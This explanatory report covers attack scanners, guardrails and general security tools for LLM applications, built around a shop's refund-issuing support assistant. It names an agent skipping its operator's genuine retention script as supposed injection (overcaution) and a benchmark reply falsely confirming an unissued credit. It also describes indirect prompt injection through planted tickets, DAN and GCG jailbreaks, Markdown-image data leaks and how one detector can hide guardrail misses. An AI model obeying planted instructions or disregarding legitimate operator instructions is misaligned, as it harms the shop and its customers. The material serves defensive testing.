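# Attack Scanners, Guardrails and General Security Tools for Applications Built on Large Language Models: What They Share and What They Cover

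## The application, its attackers and the tools on each side

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply. The application includes its prompts, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the interface its users see. These applications fail in ways that older software did not, because anyone who can get text to the model has some chance of steering it. Two kinds of product address that problem directly. Scanners attack an application to find out which attacks work, and guardrails filter its traffic while it runs. Both supplement the security tools that companies already use for ordinary software.

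### One message through a support assistant

One example of an LLM application is a customer-support assistant at an online shop. It searches the shop's help pages and past support tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds, and shows formatted replies in the customer's browser. The model chooses when to call the lookup and refund tools, so the assistant is an agent, meaning an LLM application in which the model chooses and calls tools that act on other systems.

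A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked, gives an order number and asks for her money back. The application converts her message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the help pages and old tickets with the closest embeddings. It combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the fetched passages and the message into one long prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request for a refund, and the refund tool pays it. The model then writes an answer in Markdown, a simple notation for links, images and headings, which the browser turns into a formatted message.

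Outside text enters this process through the chat box, the past tickets and the order record. The tickets are easier to overlook than the chat box because they look like the shop's own records, but customers wrote much of what is in them, and a ticket from March can stay in storage until someone's question retrieves it in October. Customers also fill in the names, delivery notes and gift messages in the order record. The help pages are safer as long as only staff can edit them.

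The application can also do harm at three places. One is the refund tool, which pays out money, and how much it can pay out depends on what it checks. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test environment built around a very similar refund desk, the refund tool checks that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. A separate tool checks whether the customer is entitled to a refund, but it runs only if the model calls it. We assume that the shop's refund tool works the same way.

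The reply's text is another exit, since it can contain a stranger's address or a promise the shop never made. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue one. It is wrong for the reply to confirm the credit, even though no money has moved. The last exit is the formatting. To display an image, a browser requests it from some address, and that request can carry data out. *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the security vendor Wiz, describes an attack in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant leaked secrets through rendered Markdown without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025.

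### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. The injection is direct if the user types the text and indirect if the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result.

A customer who talks the assistant into refunding an order long past its return window has carried out a direct injection. He wants the shop's money and works in his own chat session. An indirect injection can come from someone who never opens the chat. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4. The attacker leaves instructions where the application is likely to retrieve them. When an innocent user later asks a question, the application fetches the planted text and the model acts on it. The model may misuse its tools, send data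 to the attacker or mislead the user. The paper separates passive delivery, where the attacker waits for a search to find the text, from active delivery, such as an email that an assistant will process. A support ticket has elements of both, because anybody can send one to the shop and a search may then retrieve it during another customer's conversation.

Such attacks also happen outside research. The Record, a security news outlet, reports that attackers have used prompt injection to discover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's new Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant.

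A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output that its makers trained it to refuse or that an application's developer told it to refuse. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", objected to the common practice of using the two terms interchangeably in a March 2024 post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, by the scanner maker Promptfoo, makes much the same distinction between attacks on the application and attacks on the model.

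In practice one typed message can be both, but the distinction still helps an assessor interpret a test result. If a customer gets the assistant to write abuse, the shop is embarrassed, and better refusal training by the model's maker might well prevent it from happening again. Such training is little help when a planted ticket gets the assistant to refund the wrong order, because issuing refunds is the assistant's job and nothing about the act looks forbidden.

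### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers met a similar problem with databases nearly thirty years ago. If a program pastes a customer's text into a database command, the customer can type a command of their own. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. The remedy is the parameterised query. In the shop's order lookup, the program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the order number separately to fill it. The database compares that value with its order numbers, and no choice of characters will turn it into a command.

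An LLM has no such gap. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next token and treats the developer's rules and the customer's complaint alike as text to continue. He therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be cured as thoroughly as parameterised queries cured SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning a helper with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can talk it into using. To judge the danger, he suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct control of the model's tools. In the shop's case, that means a stranger operating the refund tool.

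Developers label the parts of a prompt with role tags, which mark whether text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Developers of current models train them to give each role a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep these roles apart. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and trained them on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only from the tag. When they ran the probes on conversations, they found that the model internally represented text that sounded like a user largely as user text, even when it was tagged as tool output. The degree of confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least confusion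 and 70% of the time where they found the most.

Labels are still useful. David C acknowledges that marking the data sections of a prompt makes injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice, but says they do not create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

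Conversely, a model can mistake a genuine instruction for an attack. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a refund agent whose operator had told it to go through a retention script before refunding anyone. The agent replied that the wording showed "classic prompt-injection patterns" and skipped the script. It still kept to its $500 refund limit and passed the customer's $899 claim to a billing administrator. Making a model more likely to reject injected commands may make this error more common.

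Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a model open to false claims in the data. In another support task of the Era by Eon benchmark, the user wants a short status update on a ticket, and the ticket holds a planted comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. Strictly speaking, the comment contains no instruction, so a model that obeyed no instructions found in tickets could still repeat the claim as fact.

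### The ten OWASP risks

Injection is one entry in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026, ranking the entries by a community vote and, for the first time, incident records. The definitions below follow three accounts of that edition: Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an article that SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP, and a guide by Respan (2026), which sells a tool for attacking one's own agents. The examples all come from the shop.

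| Risk | Meaning | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | A past ticket steers the assistant into a refund that the policy rules out |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel | A reply includes another customer's address |
| Excessive agency | Needless functions, permissions or autonomy let a bad output do damage | The refund tool pays without checking entitlement |
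| Supply chain | A model, dataset or other outside component is unsafe or is not what it claims to be | The shop installs a model file that someone has altered |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that the system learns from or retrieves | A batch of fake tickets establishes a false returns policy |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model causes outages, ruinous bills or theft of the model by copying | A script sends long messages all night at the shop's expense |
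| Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output looks credible enough to act on | The assistant invents a delivery date |
| Hidden context exposure | An outsider extracts instructions or other context not meant for users | A customer learns the rules by which the assistant grants refunds |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search expose or distort what the model retrieves | The search returns tickets that the customer has no right to see |
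| Improper output handling | The application passes model output to another component without checking it | The browser runs a script that the reply contained |

Several of these failures can happen without an attacker. In one *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) test, an order lookup gives a total of five orders but returns only three, with some fields blank. The agent should report the three orders, say that some fields are blank and point out the mismatch. If it makes up the missing data instead, it produces misinformation in response to a tool fault rather than an attack.

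A single incident can also fall into more than one category. When a planted ticket leads to a wrongful refund, the ticket is a case of prompt injection, and the unchecked refund tool is a case of excessive agency. Respan says excessive agency covers the damaging action whatever caused the model to misbehave. This is useful to an assessor because an entitlement check inside the refund tool would stop the payment whether an attacker had manipulated the model or the model had made a mistake.

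Such an assessment should identify risks by name rather than number, or at least give the edition with each number. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but moved eight of them, and renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure". In Respan's table of the editions, LLM06 is sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. A shop that reads a 2025 finding labelled LLM06 under the 2026 numbering might limit message volume and leave its refund tool unchanged.

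In December 2025, OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for systems where the model acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. The support assistant falls partly under both lists, and Respan reports that OWASP advises reading the two together in such cases.

### Scanners, guardrails and general security tools

A scanner sends many attack prompts to an application or a model and reports which of them succeeded. To test the support assistant, it might send messages through the chat box as a customer would, or place test tickets in a copy of the ticket store and see what the assistant does when the search fetches them. A guardrail inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls while the application runs, and can block or change them. The shop could use one guardrail to check each message before it reaches the model, another to check every refund request, and a third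 to check the reply before it reaches the browser. David C advises buyers of such products to beware of any maker who claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for makers who can explain how they reduce it.

General security tools are made for ordinary software. Code scanners read a program's source for known kinds of mistake and, unlike the scanners above, send no prompts. Dependency scanners look for known vulnerabilities in the outside components a program uses, web application firewalls filter web traffic, and access controls decide who may read or change what. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* adds monitoring systems, such as intrusion detection. IBM, which sells security products, says these can help a security team notice an injection in progress. None of these tools needs to interpret a conversation to be useful. For example, if the order database lets the lookup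 tool open only the logged-in customer's orders, no wording of a request can make the tool open another customer's order.

People in security call scanners "offensive" tools because they work by attacking, whatever the purpose. Defenders run them on their own systems to find weaknesses before somebody else does, a practice known as red teaming. OWASP's directory of AI security products lists AI and agentic red teaming next to generative AI security and agentic security, and Respan tells customers in its advertising to point its attack tool at the agent they have deployed. Sending the same prompts to another company's assistant without permission would be an attack in the ordinary sense.

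Someone who has to judge the support assistant's defences may well start with a scanner's report, a guardrail's log and the findings of whatever general tools the shop already runs. Three questions then need an answer:

1. How far can one trust a scanner's verdict that an attack worked, or a guardrail's record that it blocked one, given that the two kinds of tool consist largely of the same parts?
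2. Which of the assistant's failures do general security tools already catch?
3. For what share of the assistant's attack paths is there evidence that a control works?

An attack path is a route from a place where an attacker can put text or files to a harm that the application can cause. The share in the last question is the application's coverage. The chat box, the past tickets and the order record can each lead to the refund tool, the words of the reply or its formatting, which makes nine paths for text alone. This count excludes paths through files and the underlying components.

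## What scanners and guardrails have in common

A scanner uses an evaluator to decide whether an attack succeeded, and a guardrail uses a component usually called a detector to decide whether a piece of text is dangerous. How far to trust a scanner's verdict or a guardrail's decision to block a message depends on these components. Evaluators and detectors often work by the same method, and in some products they also share people and data.

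### Inside a scanner

garak is a free scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. garak does the same with prompts.

Each run needs a connection to the target, and garak calls this connection a generator. The target can be any function or web service that takes text and returns text. The shop could connect garak to the bare model or to the web address behind the chat box, but only the chat address would include the system prompt, the retrieved tickets and the tools in the test.

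Probes supply the attacks, each aimed at one kind of failure, and a run can send thousands of prompts. Some probes replay a fixed collection, such as the "DAN" jailbreaks (short for "do anything now") that circulate online. Others search automatically for new attack strings. The atkgen group of probes uses a small language model to converse with the target and steer it towards a failure. garak can also rewrite a probe's prompts before sending them, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

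Detectors then score the replies, so garak's detectors act as evaluators, although NVIDIA's current reference manual for garak lists "evaluators" as a separate kind of plugin. The simplest detectors search for a fixed string, such as "Developer Mode", which may appear in the reply if a DAN prompt works. The detector for invented software packages checks whether each package that the model recommended exists in a public registry. Other detectors are classifiers trained to recognise, for example, toxic text. A component called the harness passes each probe's replies to the detectors that fit that probe's goal.

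Derczynski and colleagues admit that a fixed string catches only the known problem it was written for. Classifiers are more flexible, but their results depend on the cutoff. When the team tested atkgen, they counted a reply as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5. By that measure, GPT-4 had a toxicity rate of 2.9% and the much older GPT-2 had a rate of 17.0%. A different cutoff could have changed both rates.

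garak writes three reports. A full log holds every prompt with its reply and detector results, a "hitlog" holds only the apparent successes, and a web page summarises the run. The summary can group results by the OWASP list or by another taxonomy, and the headline results change with the grouping. Since evaluators make mistakes, an assessor should ask for the full log. The hitlog contains no attacks that the detectors missed.

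These tools all examine text, so they can miss what the support assistant actually does. The assistant might announce a refund that the refund tool never paid, or the tool might pay one that the reply doesn't mention. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not cover problems in the wider system, such as code execution or weak access controls. To test the route to the refund tool, the shop would have to write its own detector that checks the payment records.

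Microsoft's PyRIT, also free, has counterparts to most of these components: targets, prompt datasets, converters that rewrite prompts and scorers that judge replies. It is closer to a kit for human testers than to a ready-made scan. By the time the paper *PyRIT* (2024) was published, Microsoft's AI Red Team had used the tool in more than 100 operations, including tests of the company's Copilot assistants. The team had previously tested everything by hand, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Automation let them cover more attack strategies and estimate how likely a failure was, which matters because a model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

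### Inside a guardrail

NeMo Guardrails, another NVIDIA product, sits between an application and the model, tools and search that the application uses. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists five kinds of check, which it calls rails, in the order in which they run. The message about the cracked kettle would meet them like this:

1. An input rail inspects the customer's message before the model receives it, and can allow, alter or reject it.
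2. A retrieval rail inspects the help pages and old tickets that the search has fetched, and can remove or change passages before they enter the prompt.
3. A dialog rail follows rules that the developer has written for the conversation, and can determine whether the assistant answers or calls a tool.
4. An execution rail checks the order lookup and the refund request, including the values that go into each tool and the results that come out.
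5. An output rail inspects the finished reply before the customer sees it.

Few applications need all five, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output rails as the most common. If the shop installed only those two, it would check the chat input and the reply, but a planted ticket would reach the model unchecked. The refund request would also go unchecked, because it is a tool call and never appears in the reply. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes one remedy, a gateway between the agent and its tools that applies the rails to every tool call.

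The term "input rail" covers several methods of checking text. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* lists models that NVIDIA trained, models from the open-source community, prompts that ask an LLM to check the text, and services from other companies. Two of the simplest options, described in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. It is low for ordinary prose and high for random characters.

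One rule measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a message, because an automatic attack method called GCG attaches near-gibberish there. NVIDIA set the rule's threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG attacks and tested it on the same 50, so it was bound to detect 49 of them. It flagged 0.04% of the harmless prompts. The test does not show whether the rule can detect attacks in fluent English.

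The other rule divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it flags long, fluent text. At the default threshold, it detected 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's dataset and flagged 7.4% of the other prompts. A customer's long, careful complaint about a kettle could well trigger it. The shop's false positive rate might be lower than 7.4%, because NVIDIA found mislabelled examples among the false positives and considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering.

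Meta's guardrail, LlamaFirewall, divides the work differently. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe three checks:

- PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for explicit jailbreak techniques in user messages and tool results.
- AlignmentCheck, which Meta calls experimental, gives a large model the agent's reasoning and actions and asks whether they still serve the user's request.
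- CodeShield searches model-written code for insecure patterns. It matters for coding assistants, but the shop has no use for it.

The team ran PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. PromptGuard 2 would have cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, with 47.0% of tasks completed. AlignmentCheck would have cut it to 2.9%, but with only 43.1% of tasks completed. Using both would have cut it to 1.75%, with 42.7% of tasks completed. The recordings contained only one style of injected instruction, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that PromptGuard 2 may not be enough against a wider range.

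*NeMo Guardrails* (2023), NVIDIA's paper on its own toolkit, advises developers to combine the toolkit with the model's own refusal training where possible, especially for safety, rather than use it alone.

### The parts side by side

Five kinds of part recur on both sides.

| Part | Use in a scanner | Use in a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack collections | Prompts to send to the target | Examples for training a classifier or setting a threshold |
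| Text classifiers | Scoring the target's replies | Scoring messages, retrieved passages and replies |
| Model judges | Deciding whether a reply achieved the attack's goal | Deciding whether a message, reply or action breaks a rule |
| Pattern rules | Finding a telltale string in a reply | Finding known dangerous text before it goes any further |
| Risk lists | Choosing probes and grouping results | Choosing which checks to install |

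Scanners and guardrails draw on some of the same attack methods, such as GCG. The scanner garak can generate GCG attacks to send to a target, and NVIDIA used 50 GCG attacks to set the threshold of its guardrail's perplexity rule.

Pattern rules are the oldest of these parts. NeMo Guardrails can search text for signs of SQL injection or scripts that would run in a browser, and it does this with YARA rules, according to NVIDIA's *Agentic Security*. A YARA rule lists strings or patterns and the logical condition under which they count as a match, and many security teams already know the format. garak's fixed-string detectors work on the same principle, but they look for evidence that an attack has succeeded.

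Model judges vary widely in quality. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 as a jailbreak detector, using a prompt from an open-source guardrail. The model wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and 72% in another. GPT-3.5 is long out of date. AlignmentCheck, running on models from 2024 and 2025, detected over 80% of the hijacked runs in Meta's own test, with a false positive rate below 4%.

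The word "scanner" can mislead buyers. Meta uses it for the checks in LlamaFirewall, which filter traffic and don't attack anything. A supplier who says that an application "has a scanner" may therefore mean either an attack scanner or a guardrail.

### Pairs from the same maker

Some companies that make both a scanner and a guardrail use the same components in both. NVIDIA's pair is the best documented example.

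Galinkin, who also worked on garak, and Sablotny built a jailbreak classifier that NeMo Guardrails now offers as an input check. It converts a message into an embedding, which it passes to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on whether the message is a jailbreak. For the training data, they combined two public datasets with 126 jailbreaks they had generated with garak. After they removed duplicates, 1,580 jailbreaks remained, so garak supplied at most 8% of them.

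Most of the classifier's public training data came from a collection of real jailbreaks by Xinyue Shen and colleagues. Derczynski and colleagues cite the same research as the basis for garak's DAN probes. If the shop installs this classifier and then attacks it with those probes, some of the test prompts may also be in the classifier's training data.

The size of this overlap in the commercial product is unclear. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, the product's description page, confirms that NVIDIA used garak to add jailbreaks to the training data. However, the page lists different public datasets from the research paper but reports the same test scores. A buyer who needs to know which attacks were used in training would have to ask NVIDIA.

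garak also has a ready-made connection to NeMo Guardrails. As NVIDIA's *garak.generators.guardrails* explains, a user gives garak the location of a guardrail configuration, and garak sends its prompts through the rails one at a time. In NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, the company reports such a scan of a sample chatbot. The bot resisted 27.3% of the DAN attacks with no protection and 61.3% with written instructions and dialog rails. Oddly, the figure slipped to 52.7% when NVIDIA added checks in which a model reviews the input and output. The bot ran on a GPT-3.5 model, so these rates are of historical interest only. NVIDIA now also packages garak as NeMo Auditor, which NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes as an early-access product.

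NVIDIA documents shared attack data, a connection between the tools, and common packaging. garak's string detectors and the YARA rules in NeMo Guardrails only resemble each other.

The firmest link at Meta is that the company tested CodeShield in the third edition of CyberSecEval, its series of security benchmarks for language models. Testers labelled 50 pieces of model-written code by hand for each of several programming languages. CodeShield flagged 79% of the insecure samples, and 96% of the samples it flagged were insecure. All eight people who led the work on LlamaFirewall had also worked on the third edition of CyberSecEval. Meta also trained PromptGuard 2 partly on attacks from tests of earlier versions of PromptGuard.

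CyberSecEval and CodeShield may also share rules. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), the first edition, thanks colleagues for helping to build an Insecure Code Detector, which is similar to CodeShield in name and purpose. That similarity doesn't establish that the two use the same rules, but Meta publishes its code, so an assessor who needs to know can compare the rule files.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a filter that classifies user messages and documents as attacks or harmless text, roughly the role of the input and retrieval rails in NeMo Guardrails. PyRIT, also from Microsoft, simulates attacks. It is safer to assume that the two tools are similar than that they share a classifier or prompt collection, since having the same maker is not evidence of either. An assessor should check whether the documentation for the versions in use names a shared component.

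### Why similar parts perform differently

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on IBM's guardrail, describes scanners as mostly offline or one-off assessments and guardrails as something like a live firewall. This difference in how they run affects what we can expect of their parts.

Whoever writes a probe knows what the attack is meant to achieve. Suppose the shop plants a test ticket that tries to trigger a refund on order 1001. The shop can tell whether the attack worked by checking whether the order was refunded, without interpreting any language. A guardrail has only the text of a request and some context, and an honest customer and a fraudster can ask for a refund in exactly the same words.

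Meta's first PromptGuard tried to detect all kinds of attempts to hijack an agent's goal. It had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose, so it flagged too many harmless inputs. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques. At a 1% false positive rate, recall on Meta's private English test was 21.2% for the old version and 97.5% for the larger PromptGuard 2 model. As a result of the narrower scope, the classifier is no longer meant to catch a planted ticket written as a polite, ordinary instruction.

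AlignmentCheck recovers some of the missing context by judging the agent's behaviour against the user's request. This helps against a planted ticket, since the customer never asked for the actions described in it. It helps much less against a customer who wants a refund he isn't owed, because he did ask for the refund. Meta's own table of risks is consistent with this. It lists AlignmentCheck as a defence against instructions in third-party content, but only PromptGuard against jailbreaks that the user types.

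Guardrails also need to be fast because they delay every reply, whereas a garak scan can run overnight. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version of PromptGuard 2 takes about 92 milliseconds per check. The smaller version takes about 19 milliseconds but has a lower recall of 88.7%. NVIDIA's perplexity rules averaged 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. AlignmentCheck takes considerably longer than PromptGuard 2 because it runs a large model.

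Designers have found ways to reduce the delay these tools add. IBM's OneShield runs all its detectors in parallel, so the total delay is no longer than the slowest detector's. Meta's CodeShield starts with a quick check that takes about 60 milliseconds and settles about 90% of cases, then sends the rest to a slower analysis.

Scanners and guardrails differ most in the mix of traffic they handle. A scanner sends almost nothing but attacks, while most messages to the support assistant are about kettles and late parcels. A scan therefore shows little about how a guardrail treats honest customers. NVIDIA acknowledges that its scan of the sample chatbot did not examine whether the rails blocked legitimate requests, so a bot that refused every message could have scored 100%.

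### One classifier in both jobs

To calculate the effect of that mix, suppose the shop uses a single classifier both to evaluate scanner results and to guard live traffic. The classifier flags 90% of real attacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items (its false positive rate). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks.

| | Scanner run | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
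| Items checked | 1,000 responses | 100,000 messages |
| Real attacks among them | 500 (successful ones) | 100 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 90 |
| False flags | 5 | 999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |

A 1% false-positive rate produces 5 false flags among the 500 failed attacks in the scanner run and 999 among the 99,900 harmless messages in live traffic. The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but a flag in the scanner's report is almost certainly right, while a flag on a live message is wrong more than nine times out of ten. Reviewing the 1,089 live flags at two minutes each would take staff about 36 hours. If the guardrail blocked the flagged messages outright, it would stop 90 attacks but also block 999 harmless messages.

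The general formula, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and *b* for the share of items that are real attacks (the base rate), is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, better recall barely improves precision. Raising recall from 90% to PromptGuard 2's 97.5% would raise the live precision only from 8.3% to 8.9%. The shop would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the live flags to be correct.

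A scanner's 99% precision depends on half of the attacks succeeding. If the shop improved its defences until only 10 attacks in 1,000 succeeded, the same classifier would correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 failed attacks as successes. As an application gets better at resisting attacks, someone has to check a larger share of the reported successes by hand.

The calculation assumes that the classifier has the same error rates in both jobs. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because it classifies the assistant's responses in the scanner and customers' messages in the guardrail. Even with one kind of text, error rates can vary greatly between datasets. Galinkin and Sablotny's best random forest missed 22% of the jailbreaks in their own test set, 4% in JailbreakHub (prompts that people had shared online), and 81% in ToxicChat, where jailbreaks are a small minority of the prompts.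 The JailbreakHub result may make the random forest look better than it is, because that collection and most of the training data come from the same research by Shen and colleagues.

The false positive rate stayed below 1% on all three. With the JailbreakHub rates, the shop's classifier would catch 96 of the 100 live attacks and raise about 420 false alarms, for a precision of 19%. With the ToxicChat rates, it would catch 19 and raise about 240, for a precision of 7%. The classifier would miss 4 attacks in the first case and 81 in the second, but most flags would be false in both cases because attacks are so rare.

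### When to reuse a component

Scanners and guardrails can safely share risk lists and connections. If the shop files its scan results and guardrail logs under the same OWASP names, someone can easily see which risks have a control but no test. Scanners and guardrails can also share a pattern rule when it expresses the policy exactly. For example, if no reply may contain an image from an outside address, the same rule can block such replies in live traffic and count them in a scan, though a bug in the rule would then go unnoticed in both places.

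Sharing a classifier, however, can hide the guardrail's misses from the scanner. Suppose the assistant produces 500 harmful replies during a scan and an output guardrail with 90% recall blocks 450 of them. The other 50 reach the scanner. If the scanner's evaluator is the same classifier with the same cutoff, it will pass all 50, because it has already passed them once, and the report will show an attack success rate of zero. The shop should use an evaluator that works on different evidence, or at least one from a different maker with different training data. For the same reason, the shop should reserve some attacks for the scanner and not use them to build the guardrail.

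Adding a second, different component can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower judge re-examines the 1,089 flagged live messages, again with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 attacks and only about 10 of the 999 harmless messages, raising precision from 8.3% to 89%. It would also miss nine attacks that the classifier caught and delay roughly one message in a hundred. Two classifiers trained on the same jailbreaks would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be much smaller.

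A team that can afford only one model can still use it with two cutoffs. A scan can use a low cutoff because an engineer can discard the extra false flags afterward. Live traffic needs a higher cutoff, even though more attacks will get past the filter.

The shop doesn't need a language classifier to test or guard refunds. The scanner's evaluator can check the payment records to see whether money moved, and the live control can compare the order's delivery date with the returns policy before the refund tool pays.

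## Running a scanner and checking its results

The shop wants to know how often an attacker can get an unjustified refund from its support assistant. A scanner can produce a percentage overnight, but that percentage depends on what the shop scans, which attacks and settings it chooses, and above all the evaluator.

### Choosing the target

By default, garak runs all its probes against the model the user names. If the shop names the bare model, the test doesn't include the refund tool, so nothing the model writes can trigger a refund.

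Such a scan still helps a developer choose between models, since it shows how readily each one writes abuse or malware. But it is a poor guide to whether the shop will pay refunds it doesn't owe. A model that resists every jailbreak might still refund an order from last year. A model that fails half the jailbreak tests could cause no improper refunds if the refund tool checked entitlement before paying.

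The shop should therefore scan a copy of the whole assistant. The copy needs invented orders, a refund tool that records payments without sending them, and the same model, prompts and search settings as the live version. For direct attacks, the scanner types into the chat box and asks for refunds on orders where the policy rules them out, and the evaluator looks for the numbers of those orders in the payment record. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for an agent-testing toolkit, describes a judge that reads the conversation together with any record of tool calls, which is better than reading the reply alone. However, a call to the refund tool doesn't always lead to a payment, because the tool may have rejected it.

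When the shop tests the ticket route, it also needs to check that the search fetched the planted ticket. If the search didn't fetch it, the attack never reached the model, so the attempt is no evidence that the assistant resisted. The shop can check this in a log of the retrieved passages.

The Strands toolkit excludes inconclusive attempts, such as those where the target crashed, from the attack success rate. In a sample from Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, three of six attacks succeed, two fail and one ends in an error, for a rate of 60%. Counting the error as a successful defence would have lowered the rate to 50%. Attempts cut off by a rate limit should also count as errors.

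### Selecting attacks and fixing the settings

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four free scanners and found that they suit different jobs. garak had the widest range of ready-made attacks. Giskard could write attacks based on a description of the application. PyRIT gave testers full control over the instructions for the attacking and judging models but required much more work. Meta's CyberSecEval focused on models that write code, which the shop's assistant doesn't do.

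Those were versions from the second half of 2024. The review site AppSec Santa reports that garak has since gained a probe for the tools an agent can call. But no ready-made collection of attacks contains the shop's returns policy, so the shop has to write its own refund attacks.

Testers should settle the list of attacks before the first run. If they later drop attacks that fail and add variants of those that work, the attack success rate rises even though the assistant hasn't changed.

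The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* collects three replies to each prompt and counts a detector score of 0.5 or higher as a hit. It sets no random seed, so two runs can differ by chance alone. An assessor should record these settings, the versions of the scanner and the model, and the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. The shop should test at the same temperature it uses for customers. If a language model generates or judges the attacks, NVIDIA advises using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a scan that uses one model for more than one role may miss successful attacks.

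The shop should collect several replies to each prompt, since the assistant won't always answer it the same way, and run the full scan twice before fixing anything. If two identical scans give 12% and 17%, a later fall from 17% to 13% is weak evidence that a fix worked.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the evaluator marks as successful. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it in a way that keeps the evaluator visible:

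ASR(*E*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *E*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *x*ᵢ is an attack prompt and *y*ᵢ is the target's reply. *E* is the evaluator, which returns 1 if it classifies the attack as successful and 0 otherwise. A different *E* can give a different rate for the same prompts and replies.

The success rate also depends on the set of prompts. Brokman and colleagues ran all four scanners' jailbreak attacks against GPT-4o, and 55% succeeded with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. Any of these could be reported as GPT-4o's jailbreak success rate, so one scanner's figure alone gives a very partial picture of the model.

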